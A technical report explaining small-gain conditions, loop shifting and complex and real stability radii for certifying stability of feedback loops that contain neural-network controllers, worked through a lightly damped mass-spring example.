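# Small-gain conditions and stability radii for certifying learned components in feedback loops

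## Feedback loops that contain a learned component

Small-gain conditions and stability radii are tools of control theory, the branch of engineering that uses measurements of a system to steer it. They give conditions under which a feedback loop still settles down when an engineer knows one part of it only roughly but can bound that part's size. That part may be a neural network. *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (Detailleur, Ducard and Onder, 2025) traces control engineers' interest in such networks to at least the end of the 1980s. One attraction is that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function, so it can serve as a complicated control law or as a model of a strongly nonlinear system. *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (2026) still describes learned control policies as difficult to certify.

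Åström and Murray (2006), in *Feedback Systems*, describe feedback as two or more dynamical systems influencing each other. Their early engineering example is the centrifugal governor of a steam engine. The engine spins a pair of weights. When it runs too fast, the weights fly apart and a linkage closes the throttle, which slows the engine and brings the weights back together. The engine and the governor affect each other, so studying them separately does not reveal how the pair will behave. Åström and Murray also warn that badly applied feedback can cause oscillation or even runaway behaviour. The same can happen in a loop with a learned component. The plant (the system under control, apart from the learned component) may be stable on its own, and the network may be a smooth function with modest gain, but the two together may still diverge.

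### Stability and the eigenvalue tests

The state of a system is the list of numbers that, together with any outside input, determines its future. For a mass on a spring, these are position and velocity. An equilibrium is a state the system never leaves once it is there. If the state q obeys q' = f(q), where the prime means the rate of change, the equilibria are the solutions of f(q) = 0. If the system moves in discrete steps, as it usually does when a computer runs the controller, then q(k+1) = f(q(k)) and the equilibria are the solutions of f(q) = q.

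An equilibrium is stable if trajectories stay as close to it as desired whenever they start close enough. It is locally asymptotically stable if, in addition, trajectories that start near it converge to it. The region of attraction is the set of all starting states from which trajectories converge to the equilibrium, and asymptotic stability is global when this set includes every state. *Local Stability and Region of Attraction Analysis for Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2025) treats local stability as often sufficient for neural-network controllers in practice, provided that the region of attraction covers the states the system will encounter.

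One example will serve from here on, a mass on a spring with very little friction:

x'' + 0.2x' + x = w

Here x is the displacement, x' the velocity, x'' the acceleration and w an external force, in units that make the mass and the spring stiffness equal to one. With no external force, the state q = (x, x') obeys a linear equation q' = Aq. Each eigenvalue λ of the matrix A contributes a motion that goes like e^(λt), so the equilibrium at zero is asymptotically stable exactly when every eigenvalue has a negative real part. FBSwiki's *Dynamic Behavior*, a companion page to Åström and Murray's book, gives this test. For the oscillator, the eigenvalues solve λ² + 0.2λ + 1 = 0, which gives −0.1 ± 0.995i. The mass completes a full swing about every 6.3 units of time and loses a little under half of its amplitude each time.

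In discrete time, q(k+1) = Aq(k), the motions scale as λ^k, so the condition is that every eigenvalue has magnitude below one. This test agrees with the continuous-time one. For example, sampling the free oscillator every 0.1 units of time turns each continuous-time eigenvalue λ into e^(0.1λ), whose magnitude is e^(−0.01), or about 0.99.

For a nonlinear system, the usual approach is to linearise, which means replacing f near the equilibrium by its matrix of slopes and testing the eigenvalues of that matrix. According to lecture notes from MIT, an equilibrium in continuous time is locally exponentially stable if all the eigenvalues have negative real parts, and unstable if any has a positive real part. If none has a positive real part but at least one has a real part of zero, linearisation reveals very little about stability. For example, q' = −q³ and q' = q³ both have slope zero at the origin,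 but only the first is stable. The popular ReLU activation, max(0, v), causes another problem because it has a kink at zero. A ReLU network without bias terms will typically have its kink exactly at the equilibrium, where the test needs a slope.

Even where linearisation works, it does not show how far from equilibrium the system can start and still return. Suppose a component in the loop measures x and applies the force w = x³. The slope of x³ at zero is zero, so the eigenvalues are still −0.1 ± 0.995i and the equilibrium is locally asymptotically stable. But this force balances the spring force at x = 1 and exceeds it for x > 1. The mass returns to zero if released from rest at x = 0.9, but runs off to infinity if released from rest at x = 1.1.

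### Redrawing the loop as G and Δ

Learned components turn up in different places, and it would be tedious to have a separate theory for each. Control engineers therefore redraw the loop. They collect everything known and linear in one block, G, and leave the learned component in another block, Δ. The signal z goes from G into Δ, and the signal w comes back:

z = Gw, w = Δ(z)

A linear plant with state q, input u and measurement y satisfies q' = Aq + Bu and y = Cq. In the simplest case, the learned component is the controller, u = Δ(y). Then z is the measurement, w is the control input, and G is the plant, with transfer function G(s) = C(sI − A)⁻¹B. (A transfer function gives a linear system's response to an input of the form e^(st); setting s = iω gives the response to a sinusoid of frequency ω.) If the plant is unstable, as an inverted pendulum is, this G has no finite gain and the later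 theory does not apply. Splitting the controller into a linear part that stabilises the plant and a remainder, u = Ky + Δ(y), solves this problem, because K can then be moved into G by replacing A with A + BKC.

A learned correction to a model enters the loop differently. An engineer starts with linear equations from physics, finds that they miss some friction or aerodynamic force, and fits a network to the discrepancy. With an ordinary linear controller K already in place, the loop is q' = (A + BKC)q + EΔ(Fq), where F selects the network's inputs and E determines which equations its output enters. This gives G(s) = F(sI − A − BKC)⁻¹E. A proof for this loop applies only to the model, not to the machine, unless Δ also includes the error that remains after the fit.

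In sensor processing, a network estimates the measurement y from data such as a camera image. The error of the estimate matters for stability. If the estimate is y + Δ(y) and the controller multiplies it by K, the error reaches the plant as KΔ(y), and G(s) = C(sI − A − BKC)⁻¹BK. Treating the error as a function of y alone is an idealisation, since lighting and background also affect it.

An analyst has some freedom in where to cut the loop. Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, cut inside the network. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a bias and applies a scalar activation function to every entry. The multiplications are linear, so they can join the known part, and only the activation functions stay outside. For a controller with two layers of 32 neurons, which Yin and colleagues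 trained to balance a pendulum, this leaves 64 copies of tanh, a function analysts know a good deal about, but it makes the problem larger. *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops* (2025) uses the same approach and replaces all the nonlinearities of a loop with fabricated uncertainties.

The block Δ need not be learned. In the same pendulum example, gravity contributes a torque proportional to sin θ, where θ is the angle from upright. Yin and colleagues write sin θ as θ − (θ − sin θ), keep θ in the linear part and set Δ(θ) = θ − sin θ. The same kind of analysis handles all three nonlinear pieces of their loop: the network, the term θ − sin θ, and the saturation of the motor, which cannot deliver more than 0.7 newton-metres of torque.

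For the oscillator the redrawing takes one line. With a learned component that acts on the displacement, z = x and w = Δ(x), so

G(s) = 1/(s² + 0.2s + 1)

This report uses positive feedback throughout, meaning that the output of Δ enters G with a plus sign. Some papers use w = −Δ(z) instead. The choice doesn't change the size of Δ, but it reverses the effect of its sign. For example, Δ(x) = 0.5x cancels half the stiffness of the spring under positive feedback but would increase the stiffness under the opposite convention.

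### Measuring size

According to Teel, Georgiou and colleagues (2011), the strength of input–output stability theory is that it can predict a feedback system's qualitative behaviour from only rough information about its parts. This information is usually a single number per block, and introducing that number takes four definitions.

The energy of a signal w(t) is the integral of |w(t)|² from t = 0 onward. Its L2 norm, written ‖w‖, is the square root of the energy. For example, the decaying signal e^(−t) has energy 1/2, so its L2 norm is about 0.71.

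The gain of a component is the largest ratio of the L2 norm of its output to the L2 norm of its input. For a static function Δ, whose output depends only on the present input, the gain is the largest value of |Δ(z)|/|z|, so 0.5 sin z has gain 0.5. The definition makes sense only if Δ(0) = 0, since otherwise a zero input would produce a nonzero output. Yin and colleagues ensured this for their pendulum by fixing the network's biases at zero during training. When Δ(0) is not zero, one measures every signal from its equilibrium value instead.

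The H-infinity norm, ‖G‖, is the gain of a stable linear time-invariant system. It equals the peak, over all frequencies, of the largest singular value of the transfer function, a singular value being a factor by which a matrix stretches a vector. With one input and one output it is simply the highest point of the curve |G(iω)|. For the oscillator

|G(iω)|² = 1/((1 − ω²)² + 0.04ω²)

and the denominator is smallest at ω² = 0.98, where it equals 0.0396. So ‖G‖ is about 5.03. A steady push of one unit displaces the mass by one unit, while a push of the same strength that alternates at frequency 0.99 builds up swings five times as large.

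The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio of the change in its output to the change in its input, over all pairs of inputs. It is 1 for sin z, but x³ has no finite Lipschitz constant on the whole line. When Δ(0) = 0, the gain cannot exceed the Lipschitz constant, because the gain is the same ratio taken only over pairs that include zero. The gain can be much smaller. For angles up to 0.73 radians (about 42 degrees), the output of Yin and colleagues' function θ − sin θ is never more than 0.087 times its input, but its Lipschitz constant, which equals its largest slope, is 0.2548.

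### Simulation and certificates

Simulating a loop that contains a network from many starting states is useful for investigating stability, but Yin and colleagues point out that such Monte Carlo simulation gives no formal guarantee. For example, a thousand runs of the oscillator with w = x³, started from rest with displacements between −0.9 and 0.9, would all converge, but they would not show what happens at 1.1. Runs are also finite in length, so very slow growth can go undetected.

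An equilibrium can attract almost every trajectory and still be unstable. Engineering LibreTexts' *Notions of Stability* gives an example in polar coordinates, with r' = r(1 − r) and θ' = sin²(θ/2). Every trajectory except the one that stays at the origin converges to the point r = 1, θ = 0. That point is unstable because a state displaced from it by a tiny positive angle travels all the way round the circle before it comes back. So even if someone could run the system from every starting state and saw each run converge, this would establish only half of the definition of asymptotic stability.

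A certificate is a checkable condition whose truth proves stability. For the oscillator with w = x³, take the energy-like function

V = ½x'² + ½x² − ¼x⁴

Differentiating V along a trajectory and substituting the equation of motion gives V' = −0.2x'², which is never positive. If the mass starts with |x| < 1 and V < ¼, it stays in the strip |x| < 1, because leaving would require passing x = 1 or x = −1, where V is at least ¼, and V cannot rise. The mass loses energy whenever it moves, and the only place in the strip where it can remain at rest is x = 0, so by the Krasovskii–LaSalle principle it converges to rest there. This short argument covers infinitely many starting states, including every release from rest between −1 and 1. V is a Lyapunov function, and many certificates for neural networks rely on a computer search for a similar function.

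The example was easy because Δ had a simple formula. Stability is harder to decide when Δ is a network. Detailleur and colleagues note that deciding asymptotic stability is in general NP-hard even when the network in the loop has a single neuron, so nobody should expect a fast method that always returns the right answer. Practical certificates are therefore mostly one-sided, meaning that a loop that passes the test is stable, but a loop that fails may still be stable.

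Many stability certificates cover more than the network in the loop. *Synthesis and SOS-based Stability Verification of a Neural-Network-Based Controller* (2025) contrasts methods that aim to describe one network exactly with methods from robust control, which use an approximate description and so certify a large set of networks at once. This generality is useful when engineers expect to retrain the network or do not trust their model of it. But a certificate for a whole set must hold for the worst member, which makes it conservative, meaning that the test can fail even when the loop is stable with its actual network. The small-gain condition, which requires the product of the gains around the loop to be below one, is an extreme case because it uses only the gain of Δ.

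Two questions arise for any loop of G and Δ. The first is how large Δ can be before stability is no longer guaranteed. Researchers are still deriving answers for particular kinds of loop. For example, *Robust Stability Analysis of Positive Lure System with Neural Network Feedback* (2025) proposes an explicit formula for systems with positivity constraints and extends the analysis to network feedback. The second question is whether that limit can be raised, or whether some Δ of exactly that size, within the set the guarantee must cover, destroys stability.

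## The small-gain theorem

The simplest limit on the size of Δ comes from multiplying two gains. If every signal comes back weaker after one trip around the loop, feedback cannot build it up, whatever form Δ takes. Zames (1966), in *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems Part one*, proved that a closed loop is bounded if its open-loop gain, the product of the gains around the loop, is less than one. Engineers already had Nyquist's criterion, which determines the stability of a linear, time-invariant loop from how much it amplifies and delays signals. Teel and colleagues trace that criterion to work on feedback amplifiers at Bell Telephone Laboratories, and credit Zames, I. W. Sandberg and V. M. Popov with the main extensions to nonlinear loops a generation later. Zames wanted conditions that assumed neither linearity nor time invariance, so his theorem can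 cover a neural network.

To state the theorem, add outside signals a and b to the loop:

z = Gw + a, w = Δ(z) + b

Write g for the gain of G and δ for the gain of Δ. Suppose that both gains are finite, that the loop is well posed (it has signals z and w for every a and b), and that gδ < 1. Then outside signals of finite energy produce z and w of finite energy, and

‖z‖ ≤ (‖a‖ + g‖b‖)/(1 − gδ)

The proof takes a few lines. Let ‖z‖_T be the L2 norm of z counted only up to time T. Neither component can react to inputs it has not yet received, so the gains also bound these truncated norms:

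‖z‖_T ≤ g‖w‖_T + ‖a‖_T ≤ gδ‖z‖_T + g‖b‖_T + ‖a‖_T

Subtracting gδ‖z‖_T from both sides and dividing by 1 − gδ, which is positive, gives the stated bound for ‖z‖_T. The right-hand side does not grow with T, so the bound holds for the whole signal. The bound on w follows from ‖w‖ ≤ δ‖z‖ + ‖b‖. The proof truncates the signals because subtracting gδ‖z‖ from both sides is valid only if ‖z‖ is finite, which is part of what the proof must show.

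For the oscillator, ‖G‖ = 1/√0.0396 = 5.025, so the small-gain bound is 1/5.025 = 0.199. The loop is stable for every Δ with a smaller gain, whether or not Δ has memory, and the bound cannot be raised if Δ may be any stable linear system. The component 0.15 sin x passes the test. The component 0.5 sin x fails because the product of the gains is 2.51, which is above 1. That loop is still stable, because the component's force never cancels more than half of the spring force.

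The theorem also limits how strongly the loop amplifies a disturbance. For an outside force on the oscillator, the amplification factor is at most 1/(0.199 − δ), which is about 10 when δ = 0.1 and about 111 when δ = 0.19. A component just inside the bound therefore passes, but with only a weak limit on amplification.

For larger systems a computer has to find ‖G‖, and a frequency sweep can easily miss the narrow peaks of a lightly damped system. Slides by Bernharsson and Åström, *Robust Control, H∞, ν and Glover-McFarlane*, include a system with two inputs and two outputs whose norm is 50.25. A sweep over 400 frequencies found only 43.53. A bound on the gain of Δ based on that sweep would be about 15 per cent too large, so it would no longer guarantee stability.

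### Well-posed loops and the incremental version

Finite gains do not guarantee stability without the limit on their product. For example, with Δ(x) = 2x, the oscillator's equation becomes x'' + 0.2x' − x = 0, and the mass's displacement grows without bound.

Some loops also have no solution. Teel and colleagues give the example of two components that each pass their input straight through. The equations are z = w + a and w = z + b, which have a solution only when a + b = 0. This problem can arise when both components respond instantly. It does not arise for the oscillator because a force takes time to move the mass, so the loop is an ordinary differential equation.

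The theorem above bounds whatever signals the loop has, but two different responses to the same disturbance could both satisfy the bound. The incremental version replaces the gain of Δ with its Lipschitz constant L. If z₁ and z₂ are two responses to the same a and b, then a and b cancel in the difference. For a linear G this leaves

‖z₁ − z₂‖_T ≤ gL‖z₁ − z₂‖_T

When gL < 1, this is possible only if the two responses agree. A response also exists. The rule that sends a trial signal z to G(Δ(z) + b) + a shrinks the distance between any two trial signals to at most gL times its original value. By the contraction-mapping theorem, the rule therefore leaves exactly one signal unchanged, and repeated substitution converges to it. *An Observation Concerning the Application of the Contraction-Mapping Fixed-Point Theorem* (Sandberg, 1965) used Lipschitz constants in this way. Zames proved parallel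 results for what he called continuity, where a small change in the outside signals causes only a small change in the response.

The component Δ(x) = 0.1x sin(10x) has a gain of 0.1, so it passes the gain test for the oscillator. It fails the incremental test because its slope is unbounded, which means it has no finite Lipschitz constant. The loop's signals stay bounded, but the theorem does not bound how far apart two slightly different disturbances could drive the mass.

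### From bounded signals to asymptotic stability

Engineers usually want to know whether the system settles at its equilibrium after being released from some state and left alone, which is not quite the same as having finite energy.

For the oscillator, the gap is easy to close. Let a be the motion of the released mass without Δ, and let b be zero. That motion decays exponentially, so it has finite energy, and by the theorem so does the force w. A stable linear system driven by a finite-energy force comes to rest. The bounds are also proportional to the size of the starting state, so a small displacement causes only a small motion. Together, these facts give global asymptotic stability for every Δ with a gain below 0.199.

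The argument used the stability of the matrix A, and a finite ‖G‖ alone would not have been enough. Suppose the plant also contains a quantity p that obeys p' = p and has no effect on x. The transfer function is unchanged and the small-gain condition still holds, but p grows exponentially. The missing requirement is detectability, which means that the state tends to zero whenever the input and output are zero for all time. In *Small-Gain Theorem for ISS Systems and Applications*, Jiang, Teel and Praly (1994) consider a broad class of nonlinear systems in which the starting state and the input bound the output, the effect of the starting state dies away, and no part of the state can blow up without a visible effect on the output. They prove that the equilibrium of such a system is globally asymptotically stable if and only if the system is detectable in this sense.

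### Loop shifting

Suppose a network Δ with Δ(0) = 0 acts on the oscillator's displacement, and its slope always lies between −3.35 and −2.65. Its gain may be as large as 3.35, about 17 times the small-gain bound, so the plain test fails. Yet the network behaves much like an extra spring of stiffness 3, and the test fails only because it treats that spring as an unknown.

Loop shifting moves the known part into G. Write Δ(x) = −3x + Δ̃(x), so that the slope of Δ̃ lies between −0.35 and 0.35. The loop is the same as before, but its equation now reads

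x'' + 0.2x' + 4x = Δ̃(x)

The new transfer function is 1/(s² + 0.2s + 4), and 1/|G(iω)|² is (4 − ω²)² + 0.04ω². This is smallest at ω² = 3.98, where it equals 0.1596, so the permitted gain is √0.1596 = 0.3995. The network deviates from −3x by at most 0.35 times the displacement, so the loop satisfies the small-gain condition. Since 0.35 is also a Lipschitz constant of this deviation, the incremental version of the theorem applies too, so the response to each disturbance is unique.

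The shift helps because it removes the large known part from Δ and lets the rest of the loop tolerate a larger gain, since a stiffer spring with the same damping has a lower resonance peak. With total stiffness k, the permitted gain is 0.2√(k − 0.01). A network whose slopes range from −0.35 to 0.35 would fail the test, but a range of the same width passes if its centre is below about −2.07. For a single static nonlinearity, a shift followed by the small-gain test can also prove the circle criterion, the subject of Zames (1966), *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems. II*.

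The same shift supplies the stabilising linear part that an unstable plant needs. Reverse the spring, so that it pushes the mass away from zero:

x'' + 0.2x' − x = w

Here the mass diverges even with Δ = 0, so no bound on the size of Δ can guarantee stability. A base controller of −2x restores the original oscillator equation, and the theorem then covers every controller that stays within 0.199|x| of −2x. With −5x as the base, the total stiffness is 4 and the permitted deviation rises to 0.3995|x|. This kind of certificate covers learned adjustments to a controller that already works. It covers a network trained from scratch only if the analyst can find a straight line that the network follows closely.

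Teel and colleagues work through the example G(s) = 175/((s − 1)(s + 4)²), which has an unstable pole at 1. They find a suitable disc inside the Nyquist plot, with centre −8.1 and radius 2.2. Converted into slopes, this disc allows a static component between about −0.170 and −0.097. The chapter prints the range as −0.372 to −0.214, which does not match the disc. Shifting by −0.133 gives the same answer as the disc. The shifted plant is stable with a norm of about 26.9, so the component may deviate from −0.133 by 0.037.

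The part left over after a shift can be dynamic. Teel and colleagues also study how actuator lag affects a plant that a smooth control law stabilises. For example, let x' = x + v, with the command v = −2x, and let the actuator have time constant ε. The gain from the command's rate of change to the actuator's error is at most ε, and the gain from that error back to the rate of change is 2. The small-gain condition is therefore 2ε < 1, which guarantees stability for any time constant below 0.5. A direct eigenvalue calculation shows that the loop is stable for any time constant below 1.

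### Several components at once

A loop often contains more than one uncertain part. Let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be two components with the same limit on their gains, and let the known part connect them through

M = [[0, 10], [0.05, 0]]

so that z₁ = 10w₂ and z₂ = 0.05w₁. The norm of M is 10. Treating the pair as a single Δ therefore permits a gain of only 0.1 in each.

This is far too strict. A signal going around the loop passes through Δ₁, is multiplied by 0.05, passes through Δ₂ and is multiplied by 10. One trip therefore multiplies it by at most 0.5δ₁δ₂, which is below one whenever both gains are below √2 ≈ 1.414. The norm of M reflects only the factor of 10, even though every trip also includes the factor of 0.05.

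Scaling builds this observation into the test. Multiply the signals of the first component by a positive number θ₁ and those of the second by θ₂, which amounts to changing their units. Neither component's gain changes, since θ₁Δ₁(z/θ₁) has the same gain as Δ₁. The matrix does change:

ΘMΘ⁻¹ = [[0, 10t], [0.05/t, 0]], where t = θ₁/θ₂

Its norm is the larger of 10t and 0.05/t. This is smallest when the two are equal, at t = 0.0707, where the norm is 0.707. The permitted gain is 1/0.707 = 1.414, which agrees with the direct count.

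Searching for the scales by hand is impractical when there are many components. Lall (2001) shows in *Engr210a Lecture 17* that the search is a linear matrix inequality (LMI), a convex condition that software can solve. For components with gains of at most one and a constant matrix M, the problem is to find a diagonal matrix P with positive entries such that MᵀPM − P is negative definite. When M is a dynamic system, the LMI has one more unknown matrix but remains convex. Lall's example is a mass, spring and damper whose three coefficients are known only to within 10, 30 and 20 per cent. Pulling each unknown coefficient out of the equations produces a Δ with three separate entries. Separating out the neurons in a neural network produces one entry per neuron, and the scales then matter a great deal.

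The scaled test is sufficient for stability. Lall notes that it is also necessary when each component may be any linear operator, but not for narrower classes such as constant parameters.

### Gains that hold only near the equilibrium

The component Δ(x) = x³ has no finite gain on the whole line, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. On the interval |x| ≤ 0.3, however, |x³| ≤ 0.09|x|. The theorem can be applied with a gain of 0.09 only if the mass never leaves this interval, which needs its own proof.

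Release the oscillator from rest at x₀ and suppose, for contradiction, that |x| reaches 0.3 for the first time at time T. Up to T the gain of 0.09 is valid. The free motion has an L2 norm of 1.612|x₀|, so the small-gain estimate gives

‖x‖_T ≤ 1.612|x₀|/(1 − 5.025 × 0.09) = 2.94|x₀|

and the force has an L2 norm of at most 0.09 times that, or 0.265|x₀|. This still only bounds energy, and the argument needs a bound on the displacement at a single moment. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a force can displace this oscillator by at most 1.581 times the force's L2 norm. Adding the free motion, which never exceeds |x₀|, gives |x(T)| ≤ 1.42|x₀|. If |x₀| ≤ 0.21 this is less than 0.3, which contradicts the assumption. The mass therefore stays inside the interval, the gain of 0.09 holds for all time, and the mass settles at zero.

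For this loop, the small-gain argument covers about a fifth of the range that the energy function covered. But it would apply unchanged to any other component with the same gain on the same interval, including a network whose behaviour an engineer has checked only on that interval.

The guarantee also requires a similar limit on outside forces. If the mass starts at rest at zero, the same steps show that it remains safe if the L2 norm of the outside force is below about 0.108. This bound uses the interval |x| ≤ 0.257, which is the best choice in this case. Hilborne, Lanzon and Khong (2025) develop general results of this type for loops that are stable when the input energy stays below a threshold, but not under every finite-energy input.

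### Gain functions and gains over several steps

A single number also describes a component poorly when its amplification depends on the size of the signal. The output of a saturating motor stops growing, for instance, while an exponential amplifies large signals far more than small ones. Jiang and colleagues replace the number with a gain function γ. Their starting point is input-to-state stability, which requires a system's state to satisfy

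|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(‖u‖∞)

Here β is the effect of the starting state, which decays over time, and ‖u‖∞ is the largest magnitude the input reaches. The bound is therefore on amplitude instead of energy.

For two such systems in a loop, the small-gain condition is roughly γ₁(γ₂(s)) < s for every s > 0, which means that a signal of any amplitude must come back smaller. The exact condition also requires a margin that grows without bound as s grows, because otherwise γ₁(γ₂(s)) could approach s for large signals. When both functions are straight lines through zero, the condition reduces to the old requirement that the product of the gains be below one. Jiang and colleagues credit the condition to Mareels and Hill, but they added the effect of the starting state, so that the theorem leads to asymptotic stability. If the condition holds only for small s, the conclusion is local. If it holds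 only for large s, the state stays bounded and enters some neighbourhood of the equilibrium.

Teel and colleagues give an example in which no finite gain exists. A stable linear system receives its input through a saturation that limits it to between −1 and 1, and its state x drives a second system,

z' = −z + ε(e^|x| − 1)

whose output z returns to the saturation. The exponential has no finite gain, so the classical theorem is silent. But the saturation keeps |x| below the linear system's amplitude gain c, so the exponential never acts on anything larger than c in the long run. The loop is stable if |ε| < 1/(e^c − 1), which is 0.58 for c = 1 and 0.16 for c = 2. A network with a tanh output layer saturates in a similar way.

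All these versions still require each part to be stable when disconnected from the other. Angeli and Astolfi, in *A tight small gain theorem for not necessarily ISS systems*, relax the requirement that both parts be input-to-state stable. In 2013, Geiselhart, Gielen and colleagues, in *A Non–conservative Small-Gain Theorem for GAS Discrete–Time Systems*, took another route for systems that move in discrete steps. They compare the state now with the state M steps later, and do not ask for any decrease in between. Their example is

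x₁(k+1) = x₁(k) − 0.3x₂(k)
x₂(k+1) = x₁(k) + 0.3x₂(k)²/(1 + x₂(k)²)

Without x₂, the first equation keeps x₁ constant, so it is not asymptotically stable and the standard theorems do not apply. The single-step bounds do not establish stability either, because they give x₁ a gain of 2 on itself. After three steps, the gain of x₁ on itself is 0.89 and the gain of x₂ on itself is 0.787. The gains between the two are 0.5235 and 1.745, with a product of 0.914. Every cycle therefore has a gain below one, so the whole system is globally asymptotically stable.

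Geiselhart and colleagues call their theorem non-conservative because it has a converse. If the complete system is globally asymptotically stable and satisfies a technical growth condition, which every globally exponentially stable system does, then suitable gains exist once M is large enough. The converse applies to one system with known equations, so it does not show that a limit such as 0.199 is the best possible for an unknown Δ. They acknowledge that finding M can be hard. The bounds over M steps also involve the combined motion of both parts. For a loop with a neural network, the analysis must therefore bound M passes through the network and the plant together, and can no longer describe the network by a single number.

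## Complex and real stability radii

The small-gain theorem covers every Δ below a certain gain, with or without memory, but many uncertain components are simpler. A spring whose stiffness is only roughly known contributes one unknown number, and so does the slope of a network at the equilibrium. If Δ is a constant matrix, the loop of G and Δ is q' = (A + BΔC)q, and the eigenvalues of A + BΔC determine whether it is stable.

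D. Hinrichsen and A. J. Pritchard turned this into a measure of distance. They introduced a real and a complex stability radius in *Stability radii of linear systems* (1986). In *Stability radius for structured perturbations and the algebraic Riccati equation* (1986) they treated perturbations of the form BΔC, where B and C determine which entries of A the unknown Δ can reach. For a stable real matrix A, the definitions are:

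r_C = the smallest ‖Δ‖ over complex matrices Δ for which A + BΔC is unstable

r_R = the smallest ‖Δ‖ over real matrices Δ for which A + BΔC is unstable

Here "unstable" means that some eigenvalue has a real part of zero or more, and ‖Δ‖ is the largest singular value of Δ, which is also its gain. A radius is infinite if no permitted Δ destabilises the loop. Every real matrix is also a complex matrix, so r_R is at least as large as r_C.

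The oscillator shows why B and C are needed. Its matrix is

A = [[0, 1], [−1, −0.2]]

The first row defines velocity as the rate of change of displacement, so no learned component can alter it. A component that maps displacement to force has B = [0; 1] and C = [1, 0] and changes only the lower left entry, from −1 to −1 + Δ.

### The complex radius equals the small-gain bound

Let Δ grow from zero until it first destabilises the loop. Eigenvalues move continuously as the matrix changes, so at that moment one of them lies on the imaginary axis, at some iω. Genin, Ştefan and Van Dooren (2002), in *Real and complex stability radii of polynomial matrices*, start from this observation. It means that det(iωI − A − BΔC) = 0. Since A is stable, iωI − A is invertible. Dividing it out and using the identity det(I − XY) = det(I − YX) gives

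det(I − ΔG(iω)) = 0, with G(s) = C(sI − A)⁻¹B

So some nonzero vector v satisfies ΔG(iω)v = v, which means a signal at frequency ω goes once around the loop and comes back unchanged. G(iω) stretches v by a factor of at most ‖G(iω)‖, so ‖Δ‖ must be at least 1/‖G(iω)‖.

A complex Δ can always attain this minimum. Let σ = ‖G(iω)‖, let v be a unit vector that G(iω) stretches by the full factor σ, and let u = G(iω)v/σ. The matrix Δ = vu*/σ, where the star denotes the conjugate transpose, has rank one and norm 1/σ, and it sends G(iω)v back to v. The cheapest frequency is the one where G is largest, so

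r_C = 1/max ‖G(iω)‖ = 1/‖G‖

with the maximum over all real ω. This is exactly the small-gain bound. In discrete time the unit circle replaces the imaginary axis and the rest of the argument is the same.

For the oscillator, the peak is at ω = 0.99, and the smallest destabilising Δ is 0.02 + 0.198i, which has magnitude 0.199. The complex radius is relevant to physical machines, even though no spring has a complex stiffness, because a complex number can describe how much a component with memory amplifies and delays a signal at one frequency.

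### Computing the complex radius

Unlike a frequency sweep, a more reliable method tests all frequencies at once. For a trial radius r, form the matrix

H(r) = [[A, rBBᵀ], [−rCᵀC, −Aᵀ]]

Matrices with this block structure are called Hamiltonian. The number iω is an eigenvalue of H(r) exactly when 1/r is a singular value of G(iω). To see why, let u and v be singular vectors, so that G(iω)v = u/r and G(iω)*u = v/r. Define p = (iωI − A)⁻¹Bv and s = −(iωI + Aᵀ)⁻¹Cᵀu. Then u = rCp and v = rBᵀs, and substituting these into the definitions gives

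iωp = Ap + rBBᵀs, iωs = −rCᵀCp − Aᵀs

which is the eigenvalue equation for H(r). The steps also work in reverse.

The norm ‖G(iω)‖ varies continuously and falls to zero at high frequencies, so if its peak is at least 1/r, it equals 1/r at some frequency. Therefore H(r) has an imaginary eigenvalue if and only if r ≥ r_C, and bisection on r finds r_C to any desired accuracy.

For the oscillator, iω is an eigenvalue of H(r) when (1 − ω²)² + 0.04ω² = r². Bisection starts from the interval between 0 and 1. H(r) has imaginary eigenvalues at r = 0.5 and 0.25 but none at r = 0.125 or 0.1875. Eight tests narrow the radius to between 0.1953 and 0.1992.

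Hinrichsen and Pritchard's 1986 work on structured perturbations gives an equivalent test based on a matrix equation. As Hinrichsen and Plischke (2007), in *Robust stability and transient behaviour of positive linear systems*, state it, the Riccati equation

AᵀP + PA − ρ²CᵀC − PBBᵀP = 0

has a Hermitian solution P with A − BBᵀP stable exactly when ρ < r_C. The oscillator is small enough to solve by hand. Write −P = [[a, b], [b, c]]. The diagonal entries of the equation become

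b² − 2b + ρ² = 0 and c² − 0.4c + 2b = 0

The second has a real solution only if b ≤ 0.02. The first then requires ρ² ≤ 1 − 0.98² = 0.0396, which is the square of 0.199 again.

The solution also gives a Lyapunov function, V = −qᵀPq. With h = bx + cx', its rate of change along the perturbed loop is

V' = −(h − Δx)² − (ρ² − Δ²)x²

This is never positive when |Δ| < ρ, so the same function works for every permitted Δ. The calculation does not assume that Δ is constant, so it also covers Δ that varies with time or the state.

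### The real radius and its formula

With a real Δ, the eigenvalues of the oscillator solve λ² + 0.2λ + 1 − Δ = 0. Both roots have negative real parts exactly when 1 − Δ is positive. The smallest real perturbation that destabilises the loop is therefore Δ = 1, which cancels the spring term and puts an eigenvalue at zero. The real radius is 1, about five times the complex radius.

For larger systems the real radius is harder to find. The condition ΔG(iω)v = v still applies, but v and G(iω)v are usually complex. A real Δ has to send the real part of G(iω)v to the real part of v and the imaginary part to the imaginary part, so one matrix must satisfy two requirements at once. Qiu, Bernhardsson and colleagues (1995), in *A formula for Computation of the Real Stability Radius*, found how to calculate the smallest one:

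1/r_R = max over ω of μ(ω), where μ(ω) = min over 0 < γ ≤ 1 of σ₂(N(γ))

N(γ) = [[Re G, −γ Im G], [γ⁻¹ Im G, Re G]], with G = G(iω)

Here σ₂ is the second-largest singular value, and "min" means the limit as γ → 0 when the minimum is approached only there. μ(ω) is the reciprocal of the norm of the smallest real Δ that puts an eigenvalue at iω.

The matrix N(1) is G written in real coordinates, acting on a vector's real part stacked on its imaginary part. If the loop maps v to itself, it also maps iv to itself. These are two independent vectors in real coordinates, so with a destabilising Δ the loop leaves a plane of vectors unchanged. N(1) must stretch every vector in that plane by a factor of at least 1/‖Δ‖, which is possible only if its second-largest singular value, σ₂, is at least 1/‖Δ‖.

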